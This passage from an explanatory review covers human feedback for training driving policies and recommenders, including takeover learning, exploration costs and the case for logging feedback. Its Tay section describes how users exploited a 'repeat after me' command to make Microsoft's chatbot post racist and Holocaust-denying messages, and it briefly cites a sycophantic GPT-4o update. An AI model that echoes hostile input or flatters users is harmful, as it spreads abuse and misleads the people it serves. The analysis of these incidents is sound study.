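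DriveDPO's policy chooses among 8,192 typical paths taken from human driving. It first learns to favour paths that are close to the human driver's and score well on the rules. The researchers then sample 1,024 paths from the policy for each scene and mark the one with the best combined score as preferred. The rejected path is the one closest to the human driver's among those that score below 0.3 on the rules. Training on these pairs with DPO teaches the policy to avoid paths that look human but are dangerous, which imitation can favour, as the braking example showed.

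| Training | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 82.5 |
| Rules only | 87.2 |
| Imitation and rules | 88.8 |
| The same, then DPO on the best and worst paths | 89.3 |
| The same, then DPO on dangerous paths that look human | 90.0 |

Human drivers score 94.8. The policy trained only on rules made more progress than the others but caused more collisions, so closeness to human driving provided useful information that the rules lacked.

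The gains are less impressive than they look because the same rules supplied both the training signal and the final score. Those rules can miss differences in comfort, for example. Nearly every method scores close to 100% for comfort on NAVSIM, so the comfort rule hardly distinguishes between them. In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator, DriveDPO completed slightly more routes than the best of four older methods (30.6% versus 30.0%), but its comfort score was 26.8, well below the 43.6 and 46.0 of two of those methods. Shang and colleagues did not test DriveDPO in a vehicle.

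Rules can grade a thousand paths in a scene consistently, which no human rater can do. But they need exact information about everything on the road, and they have trouble with context. Yang and colleagues mention the difficulty of judging whether a lane change is natural or whether a car gives way at the right time. A rule that rewards staying in the lane would penalize a driver who moves over to give a parked van more room.

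*DriveCritic* (2025) presents a dataset of 5,730 pairs of paths from NAVSIM, focusing on situations in which the rule-based score and human preference often disagree. An annotator with more than five years of research experience in self-driving chose the better path in each pair. The researchers then trained a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, to make the same choices. A model like this could serve as a reward model, or pick the best of several paths while the car is driving.

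It is not entirely clear who labelled the pairs, though. *DriveJudge* (2026), which reuses DriveCritic's validation pairs, reports that GPT-4 labelled them and people checked the labels. If so, a model that agrees with the labels may partly be agreeing with GPT-4. DriveJudge also dropped ambiguous pairs and kept 862, so the remaining choices are easier than the full range a car would face. If a single expert made the choices, they cannot show how often two experts would agree. DriveCritic is a research tool for judging recorded scenes, and its deliberately difficult examples do not show how often rules and people disagree in ordinary traffic.

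### Rewards from brain signals

Asking people for ratings and rankings interrupts them, and they answer after the event. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure drivers' reactions directly from their brain activity. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 20 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. When the car in front braked suddenly, a characteristic peak appeared in the recordings 300 to 500 milliseconds later.

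The researchers trained a small network to predict from images of the scene whether the peak would be strong. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then used reinforcement learning to train a driving policy in the simulator, without anyone having to wear electrodes. The policy received penalties when the network predicted a strong peak, for collisions and for standing still, and a reward for keeping a suitable distance.

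The study also included ordinary RLHF as a baseline. Three people spent about ten hours making 2,000 comparisons of two-second clips, and a reward model was trained on their choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, as in chatbot training. The table gives each policy's average driving score and its reported variation. The score is out of 100 and combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions.

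| Source of the additional reward | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Human comparisons | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

Human comparisons and brain signals both helped a great deal with emergency braking. This is some of the most direct evidence that human comparisons can improve closed-loop driving, although it comes from a simulator and three judges. It is unclear whether brain signals work better than comparisons, because each average covers only five training runs and the scores varied widely.

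The meaning of the brain signal is also unclear. The peak was much stronger when participants had to brake themselves than when the car braked for them, so it partly reflects effort. A driver who handles an emergency perfectly may react as strongly as one who is about to crash. Penalising that reaction can teach a policy to avoid tense situations, which is often sensible, but the penalty does not distinguish between handling them well and handling them badly. The researchers tested only two situations, and their predictor works only for the situation it was trained on.

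## Learning from drivers' takeovers

In most cars with automated driving, a person still has to watch the road and take over when something goes wrong. Developers can record these takeovers at almost no cost. The feedback comes from someone who was in the car, rather than from a rater judging a recorded scene afterwards. Takeovers also happen in situations that the policy's own driving led to, which is where Yang and colleagues say corrections are most useful.

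### Expert intervention learning

Learning from takeovers is older than today's driving models. In an earlier method called DAgger, the learner drives, an expert works out the right action for every situation it reached, and the learner retrains on those answers. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) argues that this asks too much of the expert, because a good driver would never get into many of these situations, and people steer badly when they can't feel the car respond.

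They proposed letting the expert take over at will, and illustrated this with a rally car. The expert watches it drive, grabs the controls when it starts to skid off the track, brings it back to the middle and hands over again. Another method, HG-DAgger, already trained on what people did while they were in control. Spencer and colleagues also wanted to use the time when the expert did nothing. Their method, expert intervention learning, makes three assumptions:

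- While the expert leaves the car alone, its driving is good enough.
- When the expert takes over, the car is in a bad situation.
- What the expert does next is a nearly ideal way out.

The method turns each of these into a constraint on the values the learner gives to its possible actions. After every drive, the learner trains on all the data collected so far and drives again. In a driving task with a human expert, the learner started from scratch and learned to avoid collisions after about one minute of expert control.

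All three assumptions are reasonable for an attentive expert who wants to teach the car, but someone driving home from work may put up with a clumsy merge, take over for no good reason, or brake too late.

### Why ordinary takeovers are hard to interpret

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. About 60% accompanied a turn, a lane change, or a stop at a traffic light or stop sign. Many driver-assistance systems cannot handle all of these, so the driver may have been doing something the system wasn't designed to do. A driver's motive is harder to work out from a video than the visible circumstances, and even those were hard to classify. When the research team relabelled 325 clips, the new labels matched the old ones 79.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53.

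Takeovers can also come late. One common measure of danger is time to collision, the gap to the car in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Wang and Zhou studied 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing in on the one in front when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before.

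This can happen even if the driver is already braking. Suppose the gap is 20 metres and is closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 2 seconds. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* the rate at which braking reduces that speed, the time to collision starts to rise only when

$$b>\frac{c^2}{s}$$

In this example, the driver has to brake hard, at more than 5 metres per second squared, for the time to collision to start rising immediately. If the driver brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the time to collision keeps falling at first. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. A policy that copied recordings of these takeovers would learn to brake just as late.

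Nobody knows what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over. A driver who brakes for a merging van never finds out whether the car was about to brake too. The log may contain the car's plan, but not the plan's result, because the car never carried it out.

Wang and Zhou found some evidence that drivers were reacting to the system's behaviour. They modelled how people brake after a takeover and applied the model to the second before a possible one. They compared the share of the gap ahead that the car was closing each second with the share the model predicted. Suppose the car is closing a 30-metre gap at 6 metres per second, or 20% each second, and a human driver would have slowed enough to bring this down to 19%. A difference of that size was associated with about 20% higher odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second. But adding this measure barely helped to predict takeovers.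 The chance of rating a takeover as more likely at a moment just before one than at another moment rose only from 75.6% to 76.5%.

A developer who ignores these problems could teach a policy the wrong lesson:

| What happened | What simple training might teach |
|---|---|
| The driver left the planned route to buy petrol | This is the right place to turn off |
| The driver braked late for a slowing lorry | Carry on, then brake hard |
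| A nervous driver braked although the car was about to | The car's own plan was bad |
| An impatient driver overtook a cyclist | Passengers want the car to overtake |

### Tesla's question to drivers

Tesla asks drivers why they take over from Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. It began offering voice feedback in 2023, but drivers could ignore the on-screen question, which disappeared after a few seconds. Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* describes how Tesla made an answer compulsory in late April 2026. With version 14.3.2, the question stayed on screen until the driver chose a reason or recorded a voice message.

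Tesla changed the design twice within days. The first version offered Preference, Comfort, Critical and Other. Drivers complained that they had no good way to report a wrong turn, so Tesla replaced Other with Navigation. The next version was smaller and no longer blocked the navigation, climate and gear controls. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026), it asked "Why did you intervene?" and offered Navigation, Preference, Discomfort and Critical. Drivers still couldn't swipe it away, but they could use the rest of the screen and answer later.

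These categories address some of the problems with takeover data. A developer could pass Navigation takeovers to the people who work on routes, treat Critical ones as failures, and avoid using one driver's Preference takeovers to train every car. The categories would not show whether the driver acted too late, or whether the car would have driven safely without the takeover.

Drivers also complained that the question appears just when they should be looking at the road, and that the categories often don't fit. Some told Electrek that they tap anything to clear the screen. Random answers distort the rarest category most, and that category is also likely to be the most important. If 20 of 1,000 takeovers are critical, and a fifth of drivers choose one of the four answers at random while the rest answer correctly, about 17 of the critical takeovers would be marked Critical, but so would about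 49 of the other 980. Only about a quarter of the takeovers marked Critical would actually be critical.

In May, the quickest way to clear the question was to press the microphone button twice, which sent Tesla an empty recording. In June, *Tesla cambia su sistema FSD* (Michell, 2026) reported that Tesla had removed shortcuts, so this one may no longer work.

What Tesla does with the answers is unclear. Electrek describes them as a cleaner training signal, which is a sensible inference but not a statement by Tesla. Tesla does say in the release notes for version 14.3, reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, that it upgraded the reinforcement-learning stage of FSD's training. It attributes better handling of complicated traffic lights to "hard RL examples sourced from the Tesla fleet", and better handling of small animals to harder examples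 and new rewards for proactive safety.

Tesla doesn't explain in the notes how it finds the hard examples. It could use takeovers or search its recordings automatically. Version 14.3 came out before Tesla made answers compulsory, so the compulsory answers can't have caused its improvements. Tesla gave no figures for the effect of this training on driving. Electrek's editor had reported problems at particular junctions for years and saw some of them improve in later updates, but Tesla may have fixed them for other reasons.

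### Moving the correction earlier

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, tried to repair takeover data before training on it. Their recordings came from production cars that drivers or safety testers supervised in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each car saved the 30 seconds before and after a takeover. Navigation problems accounted for 35.8% of the raw recordings, lane changes for 33.5% and avoiding obstacles for 22.3%. After removing faulty recordings, the researchers had 11,162 segments.

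The policy in these cars proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds and picks one, ten times a second. The car follows only the beginning of that path before the policy plans again. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and the driver brakes three seconds later. The path recorded from the moment the pedestrian appears shows the car continuing for three seconds and then braking. Direct imitation would train the policy to plan the same three-second delay before braking.

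Ren and colleagues therefore created versions in which the driver's correction comes 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds earlier:

$$\text{new path}(t)=p(t+\Delta)-p(\Delta)$$

*p*(*t*) is the car's recorded position *t* seconds from now, and Δ is the shift. With a shift of 2 seconds, the new path has the car do now what it actually did two seconds later, so it starts braking one second after the pedestrian appears. Subtracting *p*(Δ) makes the new path start from the car's current position. The researchers rejected a shifted path if its starting speed differed from the car's by more than 5 metres per second, or its starting direction by more than 30 degrees.

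Moving a correction earlier can make it worse. If a driver swerved safely behind a parked lorry, the same swerve made two seconds sooner may hit the lorry, and some of the shifted paths in the study left the road. If the takeover was unnecessary, there was nothing to correct. The researchers therefore added the policy's own 32 plans and three randomly stretched or squeezed versions of each. With the recorded path and the five shifted ones, this made 134 candidates for each moment.

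They then trained a second network, the scorer, to choose among them. In ordinary driving and after a takeover, the scorer learns to give the highest score to the candidate closest to the recorded path. In the six seconds before a takeover, this lesson gets only a tenth of its usual weight, and another loss lowers the score of the recorded path:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\bar s-s_{\text{rec}})$$

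*s*<sub>rec</sub> is the recorded path's score, and *s̄* is an average of the other candidates' scores that gives more weight to high ones. This is the loss used to train chatbot reward models, with the recorded path's score in place of the rejected answer's score and the average in place of the chosen answer's score.

Ren and colleagues call this feedback unpaired because it doesn't identify a better alternative. A takeover suggests that something was wrong with the path that led to it, but it doesn't show which of the other 133 paths would have worked.

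Finally, the researchers used the scorer to correct the training examples. For each moment in the six seconds before a takeover, they replaced the recorded path with the best candidate if that candidate scored more than 0.1 higher. This changed about 34% of the examples in that window and none outside it. They then trained the planning part of the policy to imitate the resulting paths. The scorer does not have to run in the car, so the new policy needs no extra computing power there.

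The researchers tested several versions of the policy on 587 difficult scenes and measured how many each one passed:

| Training on takeovers | All scenes | Cut-ins | Left turns across traffic | Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the deployed policy) | 70.87% | 86.94% | 42.55% | 40.82% |
| Direct imitation | 75.30% | 84.90% | 63.83% | 38.78% |
| Raising the scorer's score directly | 77.34% | 88.16% | 70.21% | 36.73% |
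| Selective replacement | 81.60% | 92.65% | 72.34% | 51.02% |

Selective replacement passed about 63 more scenes than the deployed policy and 37 more than direct imitation. Direct imitation of uncorrected takeovers still did better than the deployed policy overall, especially on left turns, but slightly worse when other cars cut in.

Training the policy directly to raise the scorer's score worked less well. Ren and colleagues suggest that this policy began to produce paths unlike those the scorer had learned to judge, which made the scores less reliable. Chatbot developers face the same problem with reward models. Selective replacement limits this problem by using the scorer only once, on a fixed set of candidates.

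Other comparisons support the cautious parts of the method. Replacing a recorded path whenever any candidate scored higher changed 78% of the examples and lowered the success rate by about two percentage points. Training the scorer on pairs that treated the recorded path as the better one gave a success rate of 76.3%, about five points lower than with unpaired feedback.

However, the results depended heavily on the settings. With corrections shifted by up to 1.5 seconds, the success rate was 75.9%. Adding shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds raised it to 81.5%. Using five random versions of each plan instead of three lowered it to 78.6%. The researchers compared these settings on the same set of scenes as the main methods and gave no margin of error, so the best result may partly reflect settings that happened to suit those scenes.

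The tests also took place in a simulator, with scenes rebuilt from recordings of other takeovers. The simulator generated new camera images and laser measurements as the car moved, but the other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. A pedestrian who had stepped back on seeing the original car would step back again, even if the new policy had already stopped the car. The study is therefore good evidence that correcting takeover data can work better than copying it, but not that the new policy drives better on the road.

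### Takeovers by a computer program

Two other studies avoid the defects of human takeovers by having a program take over instead. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) both use PDM-Lite, a rule-based program, in the driving simulator CARLA. PDM-Lite doesn't need cameras, because the simulator gives it the exact position and speed of everything on the road. It monitors the policy's driving and takes over when fixed conditions are met.

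TakeAD's program took over for two seconds if it predicted a collision or if its steering differed too much from the policy's. The researchers first trained the policy to imitate the program. They then used a variant of DPO, with the program's action as the preferred one and the policy's most likely action as the rejected one. This pairing is easier to justify than it would be with human drivers, because the program drives far better than the policy. After one round, imitation alone raised the share of test routes completed without a violation from 25.4% to 29.8%, preference training alone raised it to 33.2%, and both together raised it to 34.9%. Imitation makes the program's action more likely, but does less to discourage the action that led to the takeover.

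The second study introduced TakeVLA, which trains a policy that writes a short description of what it should do before it plans a path. Like Ren and colleagues, the researchers addressed the problem of late corrections, but they did so by changing these descriptions. There is no expert driving to copy in the second before each takeover, so they gave the policy a better description to learn. For example, they replaced an instruction to slow down and stay behind another vehicle with one to stop now to avoid a collision. Because the policy had learned to match its driving to its descriptions, the warning also made it drive more carefully. In the first round, adding these warnings raised the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds.

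TakeVLA then used GRPO in two-second reconstructions of the takeovers, with other road users replaying their recorded movements. The reward penalised collisions and distance from the program's path. Both studies collected new takeovers from each version of the policy, trained on them and repeated the process. They used the same benchmark, Bench2Drive, but started from very different policies:

| | TakeAD | TakeVLA |
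|---|---|---|
| Who took over | PDM-Lite, in simulation | PDM-Lite, in simulation |
| Driving score before and after | 61.8 → 71.4 | 84.8 → 89.7 |
| Routes completed without a violation | 25.4% → 40.8% | 64.8% → 73.7% |

The training and test routes differed, but both were in CARLA. TakeAD stopped improving after four rounds. A policy trained mostly on emergencies can lose its ability to drive normally. TakeVLA worked best when takeovers made up a fifth of the examples in its imitation stage, and got worse as their share increased.

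These results show that prompt, consistent corrections can greatly improve a policy. They provide little evidence about human takeovers, because the corrections came from a program that never gets distracted, changes its mind or takes over for reasons unrelated to the car's driving, such as stopping for petrol. TakeVLA used a program partly for that consistency, and acknowledges that people normally provide takeovers.

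### Finding hard cases without takeovers

A developer can also look for a policy's mistakes without waiting for drivers to react to them. *World Engine* (2026) describes a system that replays recorded traffic and checks what would have happened if the car had followed the policy's plan. If the car would have hit something or left the road, the scene becomes a training case. This finds failures in situations where a human driver was in control throughout and nothing went wrong.

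World Engine rebuilds each of these scenes as a realistic simulation. A second model then varies the traffic, for example by making a neighbouring car cut in more sharply. The policy learns in these variations by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty and rewards for safety, comfort and progress. This training doesn't use human feedback directly. People wrote the reward by hand, and the researchers acknowledge that it may miss some of what people want from a driver.

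On difficult scenes from nuPlan, a public dataset, the original policy avoided collisions and stayed on the road 73.7% of the time. Training on recordings of other rare events left this almost unchanged, at 73.4%. Replaying artificial versions of those events raised it to 87.2%, but the car made about 30% less progress than before, so part of the gain may have come from more cautious driving. The complete system, in which traffic reacts to the car, reached 88.9% with slightly more progress than the original policy.

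The researchers then applied the method to Huawei's driving system, which runs in more than a million vehicles. The starting policy had learned from over 80,000 hours of driving. In Huawei's own simulator, the new version had 45.5% fewer collisions in rare cut-ins, 24.1% fewer at junctions and 15.8% fewer with pedestrians and cyclists. OpenDriveLab, the research group presenting the project, highlights the 45.5%, the largest of these reductions. In about 11,000 ordinary scenes, collisions with moving objects fell by 13.2%.

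Unlike the three takeover studies, World Engine also tested its policy on real roads, over about 200 kilometres in Shanghai, in two daytime runs and one at night. The new policy needed no interventions, while the original needed one, when it failed to react to a car merging into its lane and tried to accelerate.

The incident shows a weakness in the original policy, but the comparison is far too small to show that the new one is safer. A policy that needs an intervention every 200 kilometres on average has about a 37% chance of covering any given 200 kilometres without one. Even a policy that needs one every 67 kilometres on average has about a 5% chance.

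## Why developers avoid learning online

The cars that learned from takeovers did so after the drive. A car that learned during the drive would face two separate risks. It would have to try unusual paths to find out whether they work, which is called exploration and can cause a crash. It would also be driving with a policy that had changed since it was last tested. Chatbots and recommenders face milder versions of both risks, and developers also give reasons for avoiding online learning that are unrelated to live use.

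### Crashes on the road

The simplest kind of exploration picks a random action a fixed share of the time and the best-known action otherwise. Suppose a car plans its path ten times a second and explores 1% of the time. It would try a random path every ten seconds on average, or 360 times an hour. If only one in 100,000 of those paths led to a crash, the car would crash about once every 280 hours, which is less than a year of driving for an hour a day.

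Those numbers are invented. Chen and colleagues mention the risks of trial and error in robotics and healthcare without measuring them, but the risks are probably obvious enough that no measurement is needed.

The danger comes from live use, though, not from training on fresh outputs. Waymo's Driver tries new behaviour in a simulator, where a crash hurts no one. A car can also learn from its ordinary driving and from takeovers without taking random actions. An untested policy is still a risk, but developers can reduce it by testing each version before release. A safety driver helps with the risks of both untested policies and random exploration, but people often brake late, so supervision does not make random exploration acceptable.

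### What exploration costs a recommender

A poor recommendation does far less harm than a poor lane change, but a large platform makes billions of recommendations. Chen and colleagues conclude that the possible losses make traditional online exploration impractical for recommenders. They did not measure this, and live experiments suggest that their conclusion is too strong.

*Online Matching* (Yi, Chandrasekaran et al., 2023) describes a system that YouTube used to find an audience for new videos. The offline part is a model trained on logs that sorts users into thousands of clusters and links each cluster to the new videos its members are most likely to enjoy. The online part learns from live use. It keeps a running estimate of how well each video does with each cluster, and a viewer's reaction typically changes that estimate within 45 minutes. The offline part makes exploration less wasteful,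 because the system never has to try a video on people who are very unlikely to want it.

To decide what to try, the system adds a bonus to the estimated reward of videos it is unsure about. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, give a simple formula that Pinterest uses for the same purpose:

$$\text{bonus}=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\beta n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of times people have seen the item, α sets the size of the bonus and β sets how fast it shrinks. Suppose α is 0.05, β is 1 and a new picture has a 3% predicted chance of a save. With the bonus it scores 8%, ahead of a well-known picture with a 6% chance. After people have seen the new picture 99 times, the bonus shrinks to half a percentage point. If the prediction is still 3%, the new picture scores 3.5% and falls behind the well-known one.

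YouTube tested new videos on 1% or 2% of its traffic, where one new video appeared at a fixed position without going through the usual ranking model. The system suggested a new video to everyone else only if it had done well.

Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *PIE*, separated the harm of showing uncertain videos from the benefit of learning from them. On Facebook Watch, they gave about 6% of impressions to videos by creators with whom the user had never interacted. They trained two versions of the recommender on equal amounts of data, but included reactions to these exploratory videos in only one. They could then measure engagement among people who saw exploratory videos without benefiting from what the recommender learned, and among people who benefited without seeing any.

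| Test | Amount of exploration | Engagement among people who saw it | Engagement among people who only benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, first version | 1% of traffic | −0.16% | +0.08% |
| YouTube, with more videos and clusters | 2% of traffic | −0.19% | +0.15% |
| Facebook Watch | 6% of impressions | −0.53% | +0.28% |

At YouTube, the loss fell on very few people. The first version produced a gain of 0.08% on 99% of traffic and a loss of 0.16% on the other 1%, which averages to a gain of about 0.078%. The total gain was roughly 50 times the total loss.

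Facebook Watch users who both saw exploratory videos and had a recommender that learned from them showed no significant change in viewing. The separate effects of seeing the videos and of the recommender learning from them would add up to a 0.25% loss, so the four-week test may have missed a small loss. These users also formed 3.5% more strong connections with creators, meaning repeated engagement with the same creator. Such connections had been associated with higher engagement later on.

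Exploration yields less reward when feedback arrives late. When Yi and colleagues delayed the system's updates by 20 minutes, the total reward from explored videos fell by 11.8%. A 40-minute delay reduced it by 22.8%, because the system took longer to identify which videos were doing badly.

In a larger experiment, YouTube explored about ten million new videos and lost only 0.05% of engagement. That figure may depend on the experiment's design. To count how many videos found an audience, the researchers gave each test group its own tenth of the new videos, so that discoveries in one group could not help the other. Gudmundsson and colleagues rejected this design for Pinterest, partly because testing users on a fraction of the catalogue does not show how they would react to all of it.

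Splitting the catalogue can itself reduce viewing. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) found that when viewers could see new and little-known posts from a smaller share of creators, brief views of such posts fell by only 1.2%, but views lasting ten seconds fell by 16.7% and completed views by 19.0%. YouTube's 0.05% excludes any such loss because both of its groups had the same small share of new videos.

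Over longer periods, exploration can make up for its early losses. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) reports that showing content the system is less certain about often lowers engagement at first, but enlarges the range of content a short-video platform can recommend, and engagement later rises. Pinterest tested something similar by limiting one group of users to content created before the experiment began. It let another group see newer content too, and removed an equal amount of content at random so that both groups had the same amount to choose from. The group with newer content did worse at first, but better retention eventually outweighed the early losses. Some of that benefit must come from people liking new content, regardless of how Pinterest finds it.

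Exploration may not worsen even short-term results if the system chooses well. *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System* (2023) tested a bandit method, which balances trying uncertain options against repeating what has worked, on a platform with over a billion users. Plays of short videos rose by about 0.5%.

Companies are more likely to publish exploration systems that worked, and none of these figures is expressed in money. The figures also come from systems that filter out unsafe or low-quality videos before anyone sees them. Pinterest set strict limits on how much overall engagement a new exploration method could lose. Even so, the losses are fractions of a percent, and the company can choose what share of users or impressions they affect. Such losses are a good reason to limit exploration but a weak reason to avoid it entirely.

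A company can also try out videos on live users and still train offline. Kuaishou inserted random videos into ordinary feeds and released the records publicly as the KuaiRand dataset. *When Category Means Move* (2026) analyses 893,793 of these insertions, shown to 26,998 people, or about 33 per person. The records show researchers how people reacted to videos that the normal recommender might never have picked, and no policy had to change while people were watching.

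### Waiting for raters

A different problem with fresh human labels is that people judge answers far more slowly than a language model writes them. Suppose training a chatbot takes 1,000 updates, each update needs 256 comparisons, and each comparison takes a rater one minute. The raters would need about 4,270 hours, which would cost about $85,000 at $20 an hour. Forty raters working eight hours a day would take more than 13 days, and the computers would sit idle for most of that time.

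The wage and the timings are invented, but the number of comparisons is realistic. Meta collected more than five times as many for Llama 2. A large developer can evidently afford the labels, which offline learning needs too. Online learning adds the wait for labels during training and the need to have raters available whenever labels are required.

*LaViPlan* (Oh, 2025), a paper on self-driving, makes the usual objection that RLHF is expensive because it depends heavily on human labour. Oh presents this as background to a different method, not as a measured result. The objection is stronger for driving, which is harder to judge than a chatbot's answer, and for specialist work, where one comparison may take a lawyer an hour.

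The standard remedy is a reward model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Natural Language Processing*, describe InstructGPT's reward model as a user simulator because it gives the policy feedback in place of a person. The policy can then train entirely on outputs it generates during training, while the human labels stay fixed. Collecting new labels in repeated rounds, as Anthropic did, is a middle option between live raters and an old dataset. It updates the labels without making training wait for every judgement.

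### The argument for logging feedback

In 2020, Kreutzer and colleagues made the best-known case against using live feedback to update language systems such as machine translation and customer-service chatbots. They had three worries.

Some feedback is hostile, inappropriate or unrepresentative. A group of users might mark good translations as bad for fun, or the few people who give ratings might want something most users don't.

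A system can also misread honest feedback. If a user gives a 30-word translation a low rating because one word is wrong, a simple update makes all 30 words less likely. Kreutzer and colleagues cite simulations in which translation systems that learned online performed poorly when the ratings were as noisy as human ratings.

Finally, an update can make the policy worse. In online learning, users encounter the changed policy immediately, and their reactions to it become the next training data.

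They conclude that updating online is "too risky". A developer should instead store each input, the output that the user saw and the judgement it received, then train a new version offline. Importance weighting can help correct for the old policy's choices.

Their concern is with live use, and they accept having a policy write new outputs for a reward model during training. They recommend a similar approach, training a reward model on the logged judgements and then using it to score outputs that no user has seen. They add that researchers still had to measure how much bias this introduces and how much noise it removes.

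The argument is reasonable, but logging directly addresses only the third worry. Logged ratings can still be hostile, and a low rating still doesn't identify the wrong word. Kreutzer and colleagues themselves cite logged ratings from an online shopping site that were too noisy for a translation system to learn from.

Logging feedback gives a developer time to look for coordinated attacks, throw out raters who contradict themselves and test the new version before anyone uses it. But the developer has to look for the right things, as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update showed. Cursor tests Composer before each release, which provides some of the protection that Kreutzer and colleagues wanted without making users wait weeks for a new model.

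Kreutzer and colleagues cite the chatbot Tay as an example of how live updating can go wrong, but they do not estimate how often this happens.

### What happened to Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Within hours Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, denying the Holocaust and praising Hitler. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. It is not clear that Tay learned this hatred from its users, although people often tell the story that way.

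Microsoft encouraged that reading. Before the launch, Microsoft researcher Kati London told BuzzFeed News, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets." Afterwards, the company said in a statement, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate," Ingram (2016) reported in Fortune. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* says that Tay learned abuse from users and then began to repeat it unprompted.

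The same article, however, describes two tricks that don't require the chatbot to learn anything. Users could tell Tay to "repeat after me", and it would post whatever they typed next. Many of the worst messages were produced this way. Users could also get Tay to circle a face in a photograph and add a caption, and some sent it pictures of Hitler.

The blog post *This happened* (2016) reconstructs the day from tweets and threads on the message board 4chan. According to the post, people on 4chan began trying to provoke Tay at about 11 a.m. but failed for hours. At about 4:50 p.m. a Twitter user found the repeat command by chance, and five minutes later somebody posted instructions for using it. The writer first claimed that the repeated text entered Tay's language system and reappeared in later conversations, but withdrew the claim the same day after searching for examples and finding none.

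The writer had no access to Tay's code and acknowledges that the repeat command does not explain everything. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay produced a sentence linking atheism to Hitler without being told to repeat it. Tay also told someone that the Holocaust was made up. It might have picked up such things from users that day, or equally from the text Microsoft used to build it. A commenter on the blog who claimed to have worked on an early version said that Tay was really a search engine. If that is true, the second explanation is more likely.

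The public statements also don't make clear what "learning" meant for Tay. Microsoft might have been updating a model's parameters as people chatted, adding their phrases to a store from which Tay picked its replies, or only using the earlier messages in a conversation to choose its next reply. Only the first two would be the live learning that logging is meant to prevent.

Tay is therefore weak evidence about online learning. A chatbot that never changed would have posted the same abuse if it obeyed the same command, and careful offline training would not have prevented this. The incident is good evidence that hostile users will attack a public chatbot within hours, and that Microsoft had not prepared for them.

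Kreutzer and colleagues cite a satirical poem, *The Tragic Tale of Tay the Chatbot* (Davis, 2016), as their source for the episode. In it, trolls consider hacking Microsoft's servers and spreading malware before deciding to corrupt Tay by controlling its training data. The moral is that engineers who do not know what their code will do should check that it is safe before releasing it, which is sensible. But the poem assumes that Tay learned its abuse from the trolls, so it does not settle whether this happened.

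The blog post quotes a better but much more obscure example of the danger. A developer reported that a small chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after it started learning from an online chat, and used the logs to trace this to one particularly abusive person. The developer left the bot running, and months later it made such remarks less often but had not stopped. This is only an anecdote, but the developer at least had the logs and identified learning as the cause.

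### The cost and instability of PPO

PPO is computationally demanding, whether or not live users are involved, because it generates fresh outputs during training and works with four models, while DPO needs only the policy and the reference model.

A frozen model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes of memory, at about 2 bytes per parameter. Training the same model commonly takes about 112 gigabytes, at about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer also has to store the gradients and the optimiser's running averages.

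| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reward model, reference model | 252 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reward model, reference model | 140 GB |
| GRPO with a rule as the reward | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |

By this estimate, PPO needs twice as much memory as DPO. The table leaves out the memory needed to write and process answers. Developers can use smaller reward and value models with PPO, which narrows the gap. With DPO, they can calculate the reference model's probabilities in advance and remove that model from memory.

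DPO also saves running time by training on existing answers. A language model generates an answer one token at a time, so a 500-token answer takes 500 steps in sequence. When DPO trains on an existing answer, the model can process all 500 tokens at once. DPO loses much of this saving when a developer generates new pairs in repeated rounds. Meta's preference for DPO with Llama 3 is consistent with this explanation, though Meta published no figures.

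Oh makes the same complaint about the number of models PPO requires, again without measuring the difference, but still trains online. Oh's LaViPlan uses GRPO to train a small vision-language model to plan paths around roadworks. The model keeps generating new paths during training, and a formula scores each one by its distance from the recorded path. Oh credits GRPO with removing both the value model and the reward model, but LaViPlan can do without a reward model only because a formula can measure distance.

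On easy scenes, the average error was 3.6% of the image size, compared with 4.5% for the same model trained only by imitation on the same number of examples. On hard scenes, the errors were 4.8% and 5.7% respectively. Oh did not compare LaViPlan with PPO or DPO, so these results show that online training can work with fewer models, but not that it takes less computation than offline training. LaViPlan also removes almost all human judgement, since the only human input to the reward is the recorded path.

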